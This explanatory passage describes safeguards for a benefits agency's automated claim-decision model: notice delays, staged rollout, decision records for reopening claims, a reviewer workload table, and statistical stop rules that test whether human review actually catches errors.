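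A delay gives the claimant time to supply evidence. Suppose the agency sends a notice and keeps paying for 14 days before it stops a benefit, which costs $400 for every correct decision. If a wrong decision costs a family $20,000 and the delay prevents half of that loss on average, the delay is worth it when more than about 4% of decisions are wrong. The review should come after the 14 days, so that the reviewer sees whatever the claimant sent.

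A staged release limits how many people a new fault can reach. The agency can first run a new model alongside the old one without letting it decide any claims, and have reviewers examine the claims where the two disagree. It can then let the new model decide 5% of claims for a month. If the model gets 4% wrong, it makes 20 errors instead of the 400 it would make in a full release. However, everyone else waits longer for any improvement.

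In July 2024, the computer security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without releasing it in stages. A bug in the company's automatic checker had let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers, and people had to repair many of them by hand. The company then promised to release such updates in stages.

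The agency should record the model's version and the evidence behind every decision. If someone then discovers that the model has been misreading a payslip format, staff can find and reopen all the affected claims without waiting for people to appeal. This takes storage, staff time and an occasional rehearsal. Reopening a claim lets the agency repay missing rent, but it can't return a family to a flat that the landlord has let to someone else.

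### The redesigned benefits process

The agency's four reviewers would then handle a month's claims like this:

| Claims | Number | What happens |
|---|---:|---|
| Would stop an existing payment | 600 | Notice, 14 days to respond, then review before the payment stops |
| Other high-risk claims | 440 | Review before the decision takes effect |
| Random sample of the rest | 400 | Review before the decision takes effect |
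| All others | 8,560 | The model decides, and staff can reopen the claim |

Reviewers would see the documents first, record the income and household themselves, and only then see the model's decision. The high-risk and random claims that don't stop a payment would arrive in one mixed queue, so reviewers couldn't relax on the random ones. The 31 planted claims and 69 second reviews would add 33 hours a month, so the agency would need a part-time fifth reviewer.

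Two results should make the agency stop. The first is a high error count in the random sample, which is used to estimate errors in the 8,560 claims that nobody reviews. Reviewers normally find about three errors in the sample. If they find eight or more, the agency should suspend automatic decisions and look for the cause. Chance alone would produce that many errors about one month in a hundred. If the error rate in the ordinary claims had risen to 3%, reviewers would find that many about three times in four.

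The second tests the review itself. Each month the agency picks 44 of the 440 other high-risk claims at random and lets the model's decision stand without review. It leaves out decisions that would stop a payment, because a mistake there could do too much harm. Soon afterward, an independent panel decides these claims and 44 reviewed ones from the documents, without knowing which were reviewed, and corrects any mistakes it finds. If these claims have the same error rate as the whole high-risk group, after three months the 132 unreviewed claims should contain about 15 errors and the 132 reviewed claims about three, plus any that the reviewers introduced. If the two groups show similar losses, the review isn't protecting anyone, and the agency should stop using the model for high-risk claims and have caseworkers decide them from scratch.
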